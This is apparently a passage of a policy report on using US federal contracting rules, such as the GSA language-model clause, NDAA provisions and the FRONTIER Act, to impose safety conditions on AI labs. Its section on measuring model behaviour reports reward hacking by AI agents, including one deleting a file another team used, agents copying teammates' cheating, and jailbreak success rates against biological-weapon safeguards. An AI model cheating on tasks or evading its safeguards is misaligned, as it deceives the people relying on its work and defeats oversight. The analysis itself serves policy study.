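The most detailed terms come from GSA, which runs standing contracts that many agencies buy through. At the end of September 2026, it issued a clause on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude. GSA issued the clause through a class deviation, which let contracting officers add it to contracts before any formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19, as Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

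The clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature, and the model handles government data. According to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it doesn't apply if only the contractor's internal systems use the model. For example, an accounting firm that sells an agency a chatbot for questions about travel rules has to comply. If the firm instead audits the agency's books and its staff use a chatbot to draft their own emails, the clause normally doesn't apply, although a contracting officer can decide otherwise.

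Most of the duties concern data. The June draft barred contractors from using government data to train models or for other commercial purposes, PubKGroup reported. The Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 has a similar ban on training commercial products with Pentagon information, according to Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures*. These bans affect commercial models by restricting what a lab may put into them. But the lab complies by keeping government data out of its training sets, so its private customers get the same model they would get if the lab had no federal contract.

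A few duties concern the model itself. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" it to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The contractor must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes the model more biased, weakens its safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. The government may test the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may stop using it at any time.

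The clause comes closest to covering commercial models through the word "train", because a lab usually trains one set of weights for all its customers. But the lab can train or configure a separate government version, and Anthropic already had one, Claude Gov.

The seven-day notice could reveal a change to a commercial model if an agency uses the same model as the public. A lab that loosened that model's safeguards for everyone would have to tell the agency, but it could still make the change. It could also avoid future notices by moving the agency to a version that stays the same.

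The penalties are also limited to the contract. An agency can stop using the model or end the order, and GSA capped what the contractor then owes for decommissioning at 25 percent of that order's value. Breaching Part B, by contrast, puts all of a firm's new federal contracts at risk.

### How the clause became narrower

GSA's first draft had a wider scope, requiring contracting officers to insert the clause in all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" (GSA, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, this included AI a contractor used to perform a contract as well as AI it supplied. The draft therefore had the second degree of reach, and an engineering firm that used a chatbot to help design a federal bridge would have had to comply even if the agency never used the chatbot.

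The first draft also gave the government a license to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", which resembled the term Anthropic had refused to accept from the Pentagon. The June draft dropped the license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That draft also covered only language models that process government data.

But the June draft's duties still flowed down to a model's developers, operators, integrators and service providers, including companies with no direct contract with the government, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026). GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia wrote that duties "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

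GSA largely adopted that principle. The final clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that supplies goods or services for the contract and handles government data. Suppose a software company sells an agency a drafting tool built on a lab's model, and a cloud provider hosts the model. If the lab never receives the agency's data, it seems to have no duties under the clause, even though the agency depends on its model. The software company would still have to comply, but it can't retrain the lab's model.

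The clause therefore became narrower during drafting, much as the semiconductor ban did in 2022. Even the broadest draft covered only AI that contractors supplied to the government or used in its work. Some companies still find the final version too demanding. Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026) quotes Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, as saying that several parts "could hamper technology companies" from selling to the government.

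### The rules on "unbiased" AI

In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the second, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued guidance to agencies on carrying out the order.

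The principles apply to models that agencies buy. Trump wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. A lab could therefore sell an agency a version that avoids opinions on diversity programs and keep selling a more opinionated one to the public. Limiting the principles to agency purchases also makes the policy easier to defend against a free speech claim.

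The Pentagon put the guidance into practice with a memo dated October 20, 2026, from John Tenaglia, who oversees its contracting policy. Compliance is mandatory, but contracting staff can adapt the memo's template wording to the risk of each purchase, as Harper reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). Before buying a language model, staff must obtain enough information to judge whether the model follows the principles.

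This duty to provide information can go further than the duty to be neutral. A lab that builds its government version from its commercial model may have to explain how it trained the model underlying both. An attachment to the memo notes that more information is generally available from sources closer to the original developer, so a reseller will often have to ask the lab. The Pentagon could therefore learn about the commercial model without having any power to change it.

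GSA removed most references to the principles from its own clause. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the changes and said they showed how unworkable the requirement was. But contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles if the government asks.

Civil liberties groups remain worried about the wording. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official might still use the accuracy requirement to pressure a vendor, though he considered the final text much less open to abuse. Such pressure could indirectly affect a commercial model, since a lab might change the model for everybody if that were cheaper than maintaining two versions. The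 terms wouldn't require it to do so.

### Security rules in the 2026 defense act

Section 1513 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 has more potential to affect a lab's whole business. It requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI, covering threats such as disloyal employees, corrupted training data and tampering. The department must then amend its contracting rules, or take similar action, to apply the standards to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold describe the provision in *The NDAA* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI.

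The stated purpose is to reduce risks to the department from using AI, so the department could limit the standards to the systems it uses. That would be easy for some measures. For example, a lab could keep a government version on separate servers with its own guards and access list. But if that version shares most of its weights with the commercial one, a standard that effectively protected those weights would have to cover the commercial copy too.

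It is unclear how strict the standards will be. Congress told the department to weigh their security benefits against how much they would slow AI development. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Basumallik and colleagues took this as a sign that the department would favor speed. The standards would also build on the department's cybersecurity certification program, whose next phase it suspended in July.

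Section 1533 of the same act requires the department to assess the AI models it uses, but the assessment depends on the risk of each use. The department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems, a category that excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year. A lab whose model gets a poor assessment might lose a military customer but keep its right to sell the same model to a bank.

### Bans on Chinese models

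Section 1532 bars the Defense Department from using or acquiring certain foreign AI, including systems from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and its parent High Flyer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The ban also covers contractors' use, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, but the wiki's summary doesn't specify whether that means use on defense contracts or anywhere in the business. A ban on all use would closely resemble Part B, but would cover AI instead of telecommunications equipment.

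Two Republican House committee chairs recommended barring Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from federal contract work across the whole government and from sensitive infrastructure. Their report, published on November 20, 2026, covers American companies that use these models and gives Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years.

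The contracting part of this recommendation has the second degree of reach. A delivery company with a federal contract could not use a Chinese model to plan deliveries to military bases, but it could use the model for restaurant orders. Much of the use that worries the chairs is private, and their proposed ban would leave it alone unless it involved sensitive infrastructure. (The infrastructure ban would presumably need a different kind of law, since many of the companies involved have no federal contract.)

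The GSA clause is narrower on foreign models. Prime contractors must pass its limits on foreign control to subcontractors that supply open-weight models, but not to those that supply fully open models, whose developers also publish the training code and data. This difference reflects how little outsiders can learn about a model's training from its weights alone.

### Two bills about the lab itself

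In June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, a bill on the military's use of AI. It would apply to any company that develops or provides a frontier model for the Defense Department's use. The bill defines a frontier model as one that the Secretary of Defense designates as important to national security. Covered companies would have to report certain incidents within 72 hours and others within seven days, under both existing and new contracts, according to PolicyRisk's *S4656*.

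The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would cover a company because of its defense contract, but several of the incidents the company would report have no stated connection to that contract. A supply chain compromise counts only if it could affect the model "provided to the Department". That limit does not appear in the definition of weight theft, which refers to "an artificial intelligence model", or apply to worrying model behavior, such as evading safeguards or a new ability related to biological weapons.

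Suppose a lab that supplies the Pentagon tests an unreleased commercial model and finds that it gives much better help with making a pathogen than earlier models did. Read literally, the definition would make this a reportable incident, even if the Pentagon had never ordered that model. Building a separate government version would not exempt the lab, because the duty depends on the lab's status as a supplier and on what it found. The Pentagon could still narrow the duty when it wrote the rules.

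Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed a second bill in October, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the Defense Department, subject to some other conditions. As Vincent reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026), these companies would have to:

- describe their security measures and who has access to their model weights and training;
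- disclose suspected security incidents, past evasions of safeguards and actions that a model took without being asked;
- certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete;
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering them;
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days of discovering that they are material.

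The bill addresses risks "arising from the security practices of such contractors", which suggests a concern with the company as a whole. A lab would find it hard to describe its security for the government version alone, because many of the same employees, buildings and networks support its other models. The lab might also have to list everyone with access to a model the Pentagon doesn't use, depending on how the law and its regulations define the models covered.

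The $100 million threshold would exempt small suppliers but might be hard to apply. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. These companies would meet the threshold if it is based on the ceiling of an agreement, but might not if it is based on what the Pentagon has spent.

The bill pairs these mandatory reports with voluntary guidance. A lab might have to tell the Pentagon that 400 employees can copy its most valuable weights, but the reporting duty wouldn't require it to reduce that number.

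### What happened to the bill in Congress

The Banks-Gillibrand proposal seems to have entered the annual defense bill (NDAA) before the senators introduced it separately. Section 1634 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 version, published in June as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), covers "insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors". Banks also described his reporting proposal as part of the NDAA in Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, where he was particularly concerned about Chinese nationals who work at American labs.

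Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas proposed a milder version in the House. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon issue guidance on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting spies at AI contractors. It contains no duty to report and expressly lets contractors ignore the guidance. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a separate program for the Pentagon to report and track AI incidents.

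Congress had not enacted a final version of the fiscal 2027 act by early December 2026, so the Senate's reporting duty was not yet law.

The Senate committee's bill also contains two sections that could go beyond reporting. Section 1654 would set "biosecurity procurement requirements for covered artificial intelligence models". It is the closest of these proposals to an AI safety condition, but its reach depends on whether "covered" models include those a lab sells only to private customers. Section 1635 would prohibit purchases from technology providers that share software vulnerabilities with "countries of concern". If that includes vulnerabilities in products the government doesn't buy, the ban would depend on a company's conduct outside its contracts, as Part B does.

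### Do reporting duties reach further than product duties?

The proposals suggest that reporting duties reach further than rules about a model's answers. The government has applied those rules only to the models it buys. Senators have proposed duties to report stolen weights or dangerous behavior, and these could cover models the government has never used.

One practical reason is that a lab can sell the government a version of a model that answers differently from the public one, but it can't easily keep a separate set of trustworthy employees for government work. Reporting is also less of a burden than changing a product that millions of people use, so companies have less reason to oppose it. Part B itself relies on the contractor's representation, which is a firm-wide report.

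However, the evidence comes mainly from bills that Congress hasn't passed. Among the terms already in force, the GSA clause's seven-day notice covers only the model in the contract, and the Pentagon's memo covers the commercial model only to the extent that it overlaps with the government version. Jackson's amendment also shows that some lawmakers prefer not to impose any mandatory requirements on labs, even for security.

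A reporting duty could still change how a lab treats its commercial models. To certify its answers every 90 days, the lab would need to track who can access its weights and how its models behave. A knowingly false certification might expose it to a suit under the False Claims Act. But a deadline that starts when the lab discovers a problem gives it little reason to search for problems. Part B has the same weakness for firms with poor equipment records. A lab could also report a dangerous ability to the Pentagon and still sell the model to the public, unless Congress regulated AI developers directly or added a condition on release.

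## What would a Part B for AI safety have to say?

A Part B for AI safety would have to cover selling models as well as using them, include the contractor's parent and sister companies, and set a condition that a lab can truthfully declare it has met. Congress could not do this just by replacing "covered equipment" with "unsafe models". The condition is the hardest part to write, because Part B identifies equipment by brand name and no label shows whether a model is safe.

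### Two versions of the rule

Suppose a lab called Wrenfield has three models. It sells a commercial model to the public and a government version to the Interior Department, and its programmers use a newer, unreleased model. Wrenfield has tested only the government version to see whether it would help someone with biological weapons. Suppose also that an engineering firm called Dutton designs bridges for the Transportation Department, and its staff use Wrenfield's commercial model to draft plans for private shopping centers.

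A supplier-side rule would make a lab ineligible for contracts unless its models, including commercial ones, met a condition. As an illustration, its main sentence might read:

> An agency may not enter into, extend or renew a contract with an entity that deploys a frontier model to any customer before testing the model under section 3 and reporting the results.

A user-side rule would make any contractor ineligible if it used a non-compliant model anywhere in its business. Again as an illustration:

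> An agency may not enter into, extend or renew a contract with an entity that uses, in any part of its business, a frontier model on the list of untested models under section 4.

The two rules would affect the companies differently.

| Situation | Supplier-side rule | User-side rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrenfield sells the untested commercial model to private customers | Wrenfield is ineligible | Wrenfield is eligible if it doesn't use the model itself |
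| Dutton uses that model for a shopping center | Dutton is eligible | Dutton is ineligible |
| Wrenfield's programmers use the unreleased model | Wrenfield is eligible | Wrenfield is ineligible if the model is on the list |
| Another lab, with no federal contracts, sells an untested model | No effect | The lab may lose customers that are federal contractors |

The user-side rule would require declarations from nearly a million registered firms, as Part B does, rather than from the small number of labs covered by the supplier-side rule. A contractor like Dutton can't test whether a model can help with biological weapons, so the government would have to publish a list of the models that contractors must avoid.

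Even with a list, Dutton might not know which model its accounting software relies on. The software's maker could also switch models overnight, whereas a camera's manufacturer stays the same after Dutton installs it. A reasonable-inquiry standard like Part B's would excuse Dutton for any use its records don't show, but it would also let a lot of hidden use continue.

### Uses, develops, deploys or offers

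Part B's verb is "uses". Under the June 2026 proposal in the Federal Register, commercial sales would not count as use. An AI law that copied both the verb and this reading would cover the unreleased model that only Wrenfield's programmers run, and would probably miss the commercial model that anyone can buy. (A court might still decide that running a model on the lab's own servers for customers is more than a sale.)

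The proposal also excludes testing services, which would make sense for AI because a firm that examines dangerous models has to run them and may well have federal contracts. Excluding employees' personal equipment would leave a large gap, though, because a Dutton engineer could put the same drawings into the same model on her own phone.

"Develops" would cover a model from the start of training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate labs directly, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. Covering models that early suits a security condition, since a thief can steal weights before a lab releases the model, but it would work poorly for a testing condition, because Wrenfield would become ineligible on the first day of training, before it had a finished model to test.

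"Deploys" works better for testing. In the bill, it means making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers both free downloads and paid subscriptions. It excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so Wrenfield could send an untested model to outside testers. But it also excludes the model that Wrenfield's programmers use. The bill's emergency-power provisions list internal use separately, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

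In federal purchasing, an offer is a bid. If the rule used "offers" to mean all the models a lab sells, the lab could argue that the rule covered only the models it bid to supply to the agency, which would make it a contract-limited rule.

A supplier-side law would therefore probably need to use "develops" in its security requirement and "deploys" in its testing requirement, and to mention internal use expressly. It would also need to let labs regain eligibility. A contractor can comply with Part B by removing a Huawei router, but a lab can't recall a model after strangers have downloaded its weights. If the law treated that release as ongoing, it would exclude the lab permanently. Congress could instead restore a lab's eligibility once the lab completed the tests.

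### Subsidiaries and resellers

Part B applies only to the company that signs the contract. If Congress copied that limit, Wrenfield could set up a subsidiary, Wrenfield Federal, to sign the Interior contract and supply only the tested government version, while the parent company kept selling the untested model.

Congress could solve this by defining the contractor in the way the Federal Register proposal words its ban on Kaspersky products. That ban covers any company that "controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with" Kaspersky, so similar wording would cover Wrenfield Federal's parent and any sister companies. The wording of the Iran certification would not reach the parent, because it covers companies that the bidder owns or controls, and Wrenfield Federal, which would be the bidder, doesn't own its parent.

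Under the FRONTIER Act, the revenue and spending of a lab's affiliates count toward whether the lab is large enough to regulate. But the Act defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary the lab owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but a lab's lawyers would notice it. Counting affiliates' spending together also doesn't make one company ineligible because of another's conduct, so a purchasing rule would have to provide for that separately.

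Wrenfield could also sell to Interior through a cloud company. Interior's contract would then be with the cloud company, so the sample supplier-side sentence wouldn't apply to Wrenfield. Congress could close both this gap and the subsidiary gap by barring agencies from buying any model whose developer fails the condition, whoever sells it.

### Which labs to cover

Part B names five producers. An AI law could name labs too, but that would invite the claim that Congress was punishing them, and the list would soon be out of date. The main alternative is to define the covered labs by size.

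In a letter to President Trump on May 11, 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed covering labs that had spent at least $100 million on computing power for frontier training in the past 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. The group preferred to define coverage by developer rather than by model because a model's abilities also depend on the software around it and the computing power it can use. It thought a threshold based on the model alone could soon become obsolete.

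The FRONTIER Act combines both approaches. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its stricter duties apply to labs that, over 36 months, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A lab that spent $150 million on computing power in a year and had little revenue could fall under the advocacy group's rule but not the Act's stricter duties.

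Money is easy to declare because it appears in a company's accounts, but it measures the size of a lab rather than the danger of its models. Thresholds based on computing power can also cover the wrong company. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing power used for both original training and later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). If Dutton fine-tuned a very large open-weight model on bridge drawings, it might arguably become a frontier developer. A purchasing rule should exempt such customers unless they change the model in a way that affects how dangerous it is.

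### Measuring a model's behavior

A yes-or-no representation suits a fact like who made a Hikvision camera, because the manufacturer doesn't change and honest people who check the label will agree on it. But a model's behavior is better described by a rate, which varies with the test, the setting and the model's version.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows how hard it would be to set a limit. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, a behavior known as reward hacking. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space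 deleted a file another team was still using.

Across 20 models, cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a form asked only whether a model ever cheats, every developer of these models would have to answer yes. The law would need a limit, and the rates don't show where to set it. A limit of 1 percent would admit Astra but exclude OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1 percent. A limit of 10 percent would admit Google's Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0 percent, but exclude its Gemini 4 Hydrogen, at 18.6 percent, while a limit of 20 percent would admit both.

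An average can also hide whether a model's failures are concentrated or spread out. A model that always cheated in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 percent, the same as a model that cheated in 4 percent of runs in every scenario. The first model might be safe for most customers but useless to the few whose work resembles that one scenario.

A model near the limit could pass or fail by chance. Suppose the law allowed up to 10 cheating runs in 1,000, and Wrenfield's model had a true cheating rate of 1 percent. The model would fail about 42 percent of the time. If Wrenfield could run the test three times and submit the best result, the model would pass about 93 percent of the time. The same retesting would raise the chance of passing for a model with a true rate of 1.5 percent from about 12 percent to 31 percent. The law would therefore have to specify the number of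 runs and require labs to report every attempt.

The setting can matter more than the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When they saw a cheat that had been accepted as valid work, 94 percent cheated too. Wrenfield could truthfully report a low cheating rate for single agents while its customers ran teams of agents that cheated often.

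Testers also define cheating differently. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. Gray Swan also counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, even if no rule forbids the method. AISI considers its results lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the federal standards agency, warns that its figures show what its current tool detected as cheating in evaluations and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

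Cheating on office tasks is also only indirect evidence of serious danger. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that such cheating predicts worse behavior when the stakes are higher. That argument is plausible but hard to turn into a legal limit.

More direct tests have the same problem with thresholds. Gray Swan measured a 2.9 percent chance that a single attempt would break Astra's safeguards on biological weapons. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 77 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A limit on the success rate of a single attempt could therefore look strict but do little to stop a persistent attacker.

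Models also change quickly. Gray Swan lists five new models from OpenAI and Google between November 10 and 18, 2026. A yearly representation like the one for Part B would be out of date within weeks, so a lab would have to make a new representation for each release and each major change.

### What a lab can truthfully declare

A lab can attest to what it has done much more easily than to how its model will behave.

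| Condition | What the lab would declare | Does it suit a yes-or-no answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | It ran the required tests on this version before release and reported all the results | Yes |
| Security | It uses the required measures to protect its weights | Yes, but the measures might not stop a skilled thief |
| Incident reports | It has reported every covered incident it knows about | Yes, if the law defines the incidents clearly |
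| Low rate of cheating | Its model scored below the limit | Only for a fixed test with rules on repeated attempts |
| Overall safety | Its model will not cause serious harm | No |

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident shows why clear wording matters. It includes unauthorized access to a model's weights, which a lab can often establish from its records. It also includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and two careful labs could disagree about whether the same event met that description.

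Conditions that a lab can attest to may fail to change the model. Under the sample sentence, Wrenfield could report that its model gives excellent help with making a pathogen and still release the model.

Congress could go further and require a lab to follow its own published safety plan. The FRONTIER Act would require large labs to do this and to pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor can check whether Wrenfield followed its plan, but Wrenfield would still have considerable freedom to write a lenient one.

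For the largest labs, the bill would also require licensed outside organizations to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This test is closer to what people mean by safety, but it depends on the assessor's judgment, whereas Part B does not rely on audits. A purchasing rule that required safe results as well as safety procedures would need an institution to judge those results.

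### Proposals to use federal purchasing

The idea of using government purchasing to influence AI predates the disputes of 2026. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024), a Center for Democracy & Technology report, promoted purchasing policies for responsible AI use by the government. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to OMB* called for strict criteria for model developers when agencies buy AI that could affect people's rights or safety. It also called for ending an exemption for national security systems, because the exemption covers some of the riskiest purchases.

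The published proposal closest to a supplier-side rule is the May 2026 letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group wanted the government to test frontier models before public release and to award contracts only to labs that had completed the tests and received "a greenlight for release". The tests would cover at least cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that already tests models under voluntary agreements with labs, would provide technical expertise.

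The group argued that models had become too important to national security for the government to rely on labs' discretion. Its main example was Anthropic's Claude Mythos. *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Mythos could make complex cyberattacks easier and faster. The group also asked for incident reports on unreleased models, because outsiders had gained unauthorized access to Mythos. It recommended contract conditions partly because the government could enforce them immediately.

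The letter doesn't specify whether a lab that released one unapproved model would lose all its federal contracts or only those for that model. A rule as broad as Part B would have to cover all the lab's federal contracts.

A narrower rule can sometimes change commercial products too. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, for example, requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. As the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman explains in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), suppliers found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to maintain separate federal and commercial lines. Other customers then began asking for the same documentation.

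AI safety conditions might spread this way if they were cheap and private customers wanted them. Security for shared weights is more likely to spread than limits on a model's answers, which some customers may not want.

Agencies could also start with a preference instead of a ban. Tillipman distinguishes a minimum condition, which every bidder must meet, from a factor that improves a bidder's score. She argues that a scoring factor can be more powerful at first because it changes companies' behavior before anyone announces a requirement. It also avoids a sharp cutoff, since an agency could give more credit for a cheating rate of 1 percent than for one of 8 percent without declaring either model safe.

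### Objections to using contracts

Officials could use the same power to remove safeguards. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that GSA's draft AI terms would have made companies disable safeguards that might block a government request. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants to tie contracts to safety tests, raised a similar objection, according to MacKenzie's *ARI warns GSA*. GSA dropped its demand for a license covering "any lawful" use, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that officials could still use contracts this way. According to Tillipman, a June 2026 presidential memorandum also requires defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies whose pattern of conduct is inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies.

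Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested several protections against political abuse. Reviewers would step aside if their agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the lab. That rule would probably have stopped the official who was negotiating with Anthropic from also writing its risk assessment. The government would also publish its test methods and findings, except for trade secrets and dangerous details, and GAO could audit the process. But a "greenlight" would still give officials a lot of discretion. A law that required named tests, with a published standard for passing, would be harder to turn against a particular company.

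A second objection is that contract terms can change with each administration. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand complained of "constantly changing dictates from the White House". Senators argued in an August 2026 letter that evaluating frontier models requires a statutory framework (Sen. Schiff's office, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation had urged Trump to work with Congress to put its proposal into law, because the next administration could easily reverse an executive order.

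Tillipman is more confident that purchasing rules last. She notes that the government's security program for cloud services began as White House guidance and later became law. Her other example, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification, is weaker evidence, since the department suspended the certification's next phase in July 2026. A statute would be more stable, but the FAR Council's proposed changes to Part B show that officials can still alter a rule's reach without Congress acting.

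Contracting staff are also poorly equipped to judge these conditions. Tillipman writes that they typically lack the expertise, test environments and classified threat information to assess a frontier model's cyber capabilities. She proposes that CAISI set common public standards, accredited outside organizations do much of the testing, and the National Security Agency (NSA) contribute classified information about threats. Dividing the work would also reduce the risk of giving one institution early access to every lab's models.

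The government has moved partly in the opposite direction. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, created a voluntary process in which labs may give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Tillipman accepts that the test questions must be secret, because labs could otherwise train their models to pass, but she objects to keeping the standard secret too. A lab can't honestly declare that it meets a limit it has never seen, so a secret standard would be a poor basis for a representation.

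The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, warned GSA against terms that would force companies to build separate federal products and reduce the number of suppliers. A supplier-side rule would remove the incentive to build a separate version, because a lab's commercial model would have to meet the condition too. But it could make the shortage of suppliers worse if labs left the federal market.

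### The case for direct regulation

The FRONTIER Act, led by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would avoid some of these problems by regulating labs whether or not they have federal contracts. It would require safety plans, audits and incident reports, with civil penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the lab used it only internally. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, and the lab could challenge it in court.

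Unlike a purchasing rule, direct regulation would still apply to a lab that gave up its federal customers. A fine can also be proportionate to the violation, while losing every federal contract might be too severe for a late incident report and too mild for a reckless release by a lab with few federal sales. The bill's supporters also argue for uniform rules, and Representative Scott Peters praised its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office.

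But a direct law would still have to define and measure safety. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI's proposed federal framework described its legal structure in much more detail than its measurement methods, thresholds or assessors. The FRONTIER Act would leave much of the defining and measuring to a new Commerce Department official and the outside organizations that official licenses.

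The bill is also not yet law. The House referred it to committees on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for the committee to take it up in September and add language on containing AI systems, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

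Congress could combine the two approaches by setting the duties through direct regulation and making compliance a condition of federal contracts, but it would need to make the two texts consistent. Rep. Trahan's office describes the emergency orders as the "exclusive means" by which federal officials may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an agency refused to buy from Wrenfield on that ground, the lab could argue that the agency had bypassed the required findings and time limits. Congress could resolve this by adding a sentence that preserves federal purchasing rules, as the bill's section on state law already does for state purchasing rules.

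## Would AI labs comply or give up federal business?

A leading AI lab would probably accept an inexpensive safety condition to keep its federal customers. It would be much less likely to accept one that seriously delayed or weakened its commercial models, because federal sales are a tiny part of its revenue (probably around 1 percent for Anthropic). A user-side rule would also threaten the lab's sales to every company with a federal contract, which could make up 10 percent or more of its revenue.

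### The lab's choice

A lab that cares only about profit should accept an AI safety condition if

m × F > C + L

The four terms, measured over a year, are:

- F, the revenue the lab would lose if it refused the condition;
- m, the share of that revenue that is profit, after subtracting the costs the lab would no longer have;
- C, the cost of complying, such as paying for tests, outside assessors and better security;
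- L, the commercial profit the lab would lose by releasing models later or in a more restricted form.

L depends partly on competitors. A delay costs each lab little if every leading lab has to wait for the same tests, because customers can't get a better model elsewhere. It costs much more if a rival without federal customers can release its model at once.

Anthropic is a good example because it published its accounts before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion.

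Federal sales are harder to measure. Agencies often buy AI through resellers, and no reliable public total exists of their spending on frontier models. The best figures for Anthropic come from sworn statements its executives made in March 2026, which Reuters summarized in *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, published in The Standard.

| Federal business | Amount per year | Share of $68 billion |
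|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon agreement, at its ceiling of $200 million over two years | $100 million | 0.15% |
| Recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Over $150 million | 0.2% |
| Expected recurring revenue from the whole public sector in 2026 | Over $500 million | 0.7% |

These amounts overlap, so they can't be added together. The last one may include sales to customers other than federal agencies. Anthropic also had a reason not to understate the figures, because it was trying to show a court how much it stood to lose. But the company has grown so fast since March that its federal sales may now be larger. Even so, the US government is a minor customer of Anthropic. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and discounts alone reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million, more than the $500 million it had expected from the public sector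 in a year.

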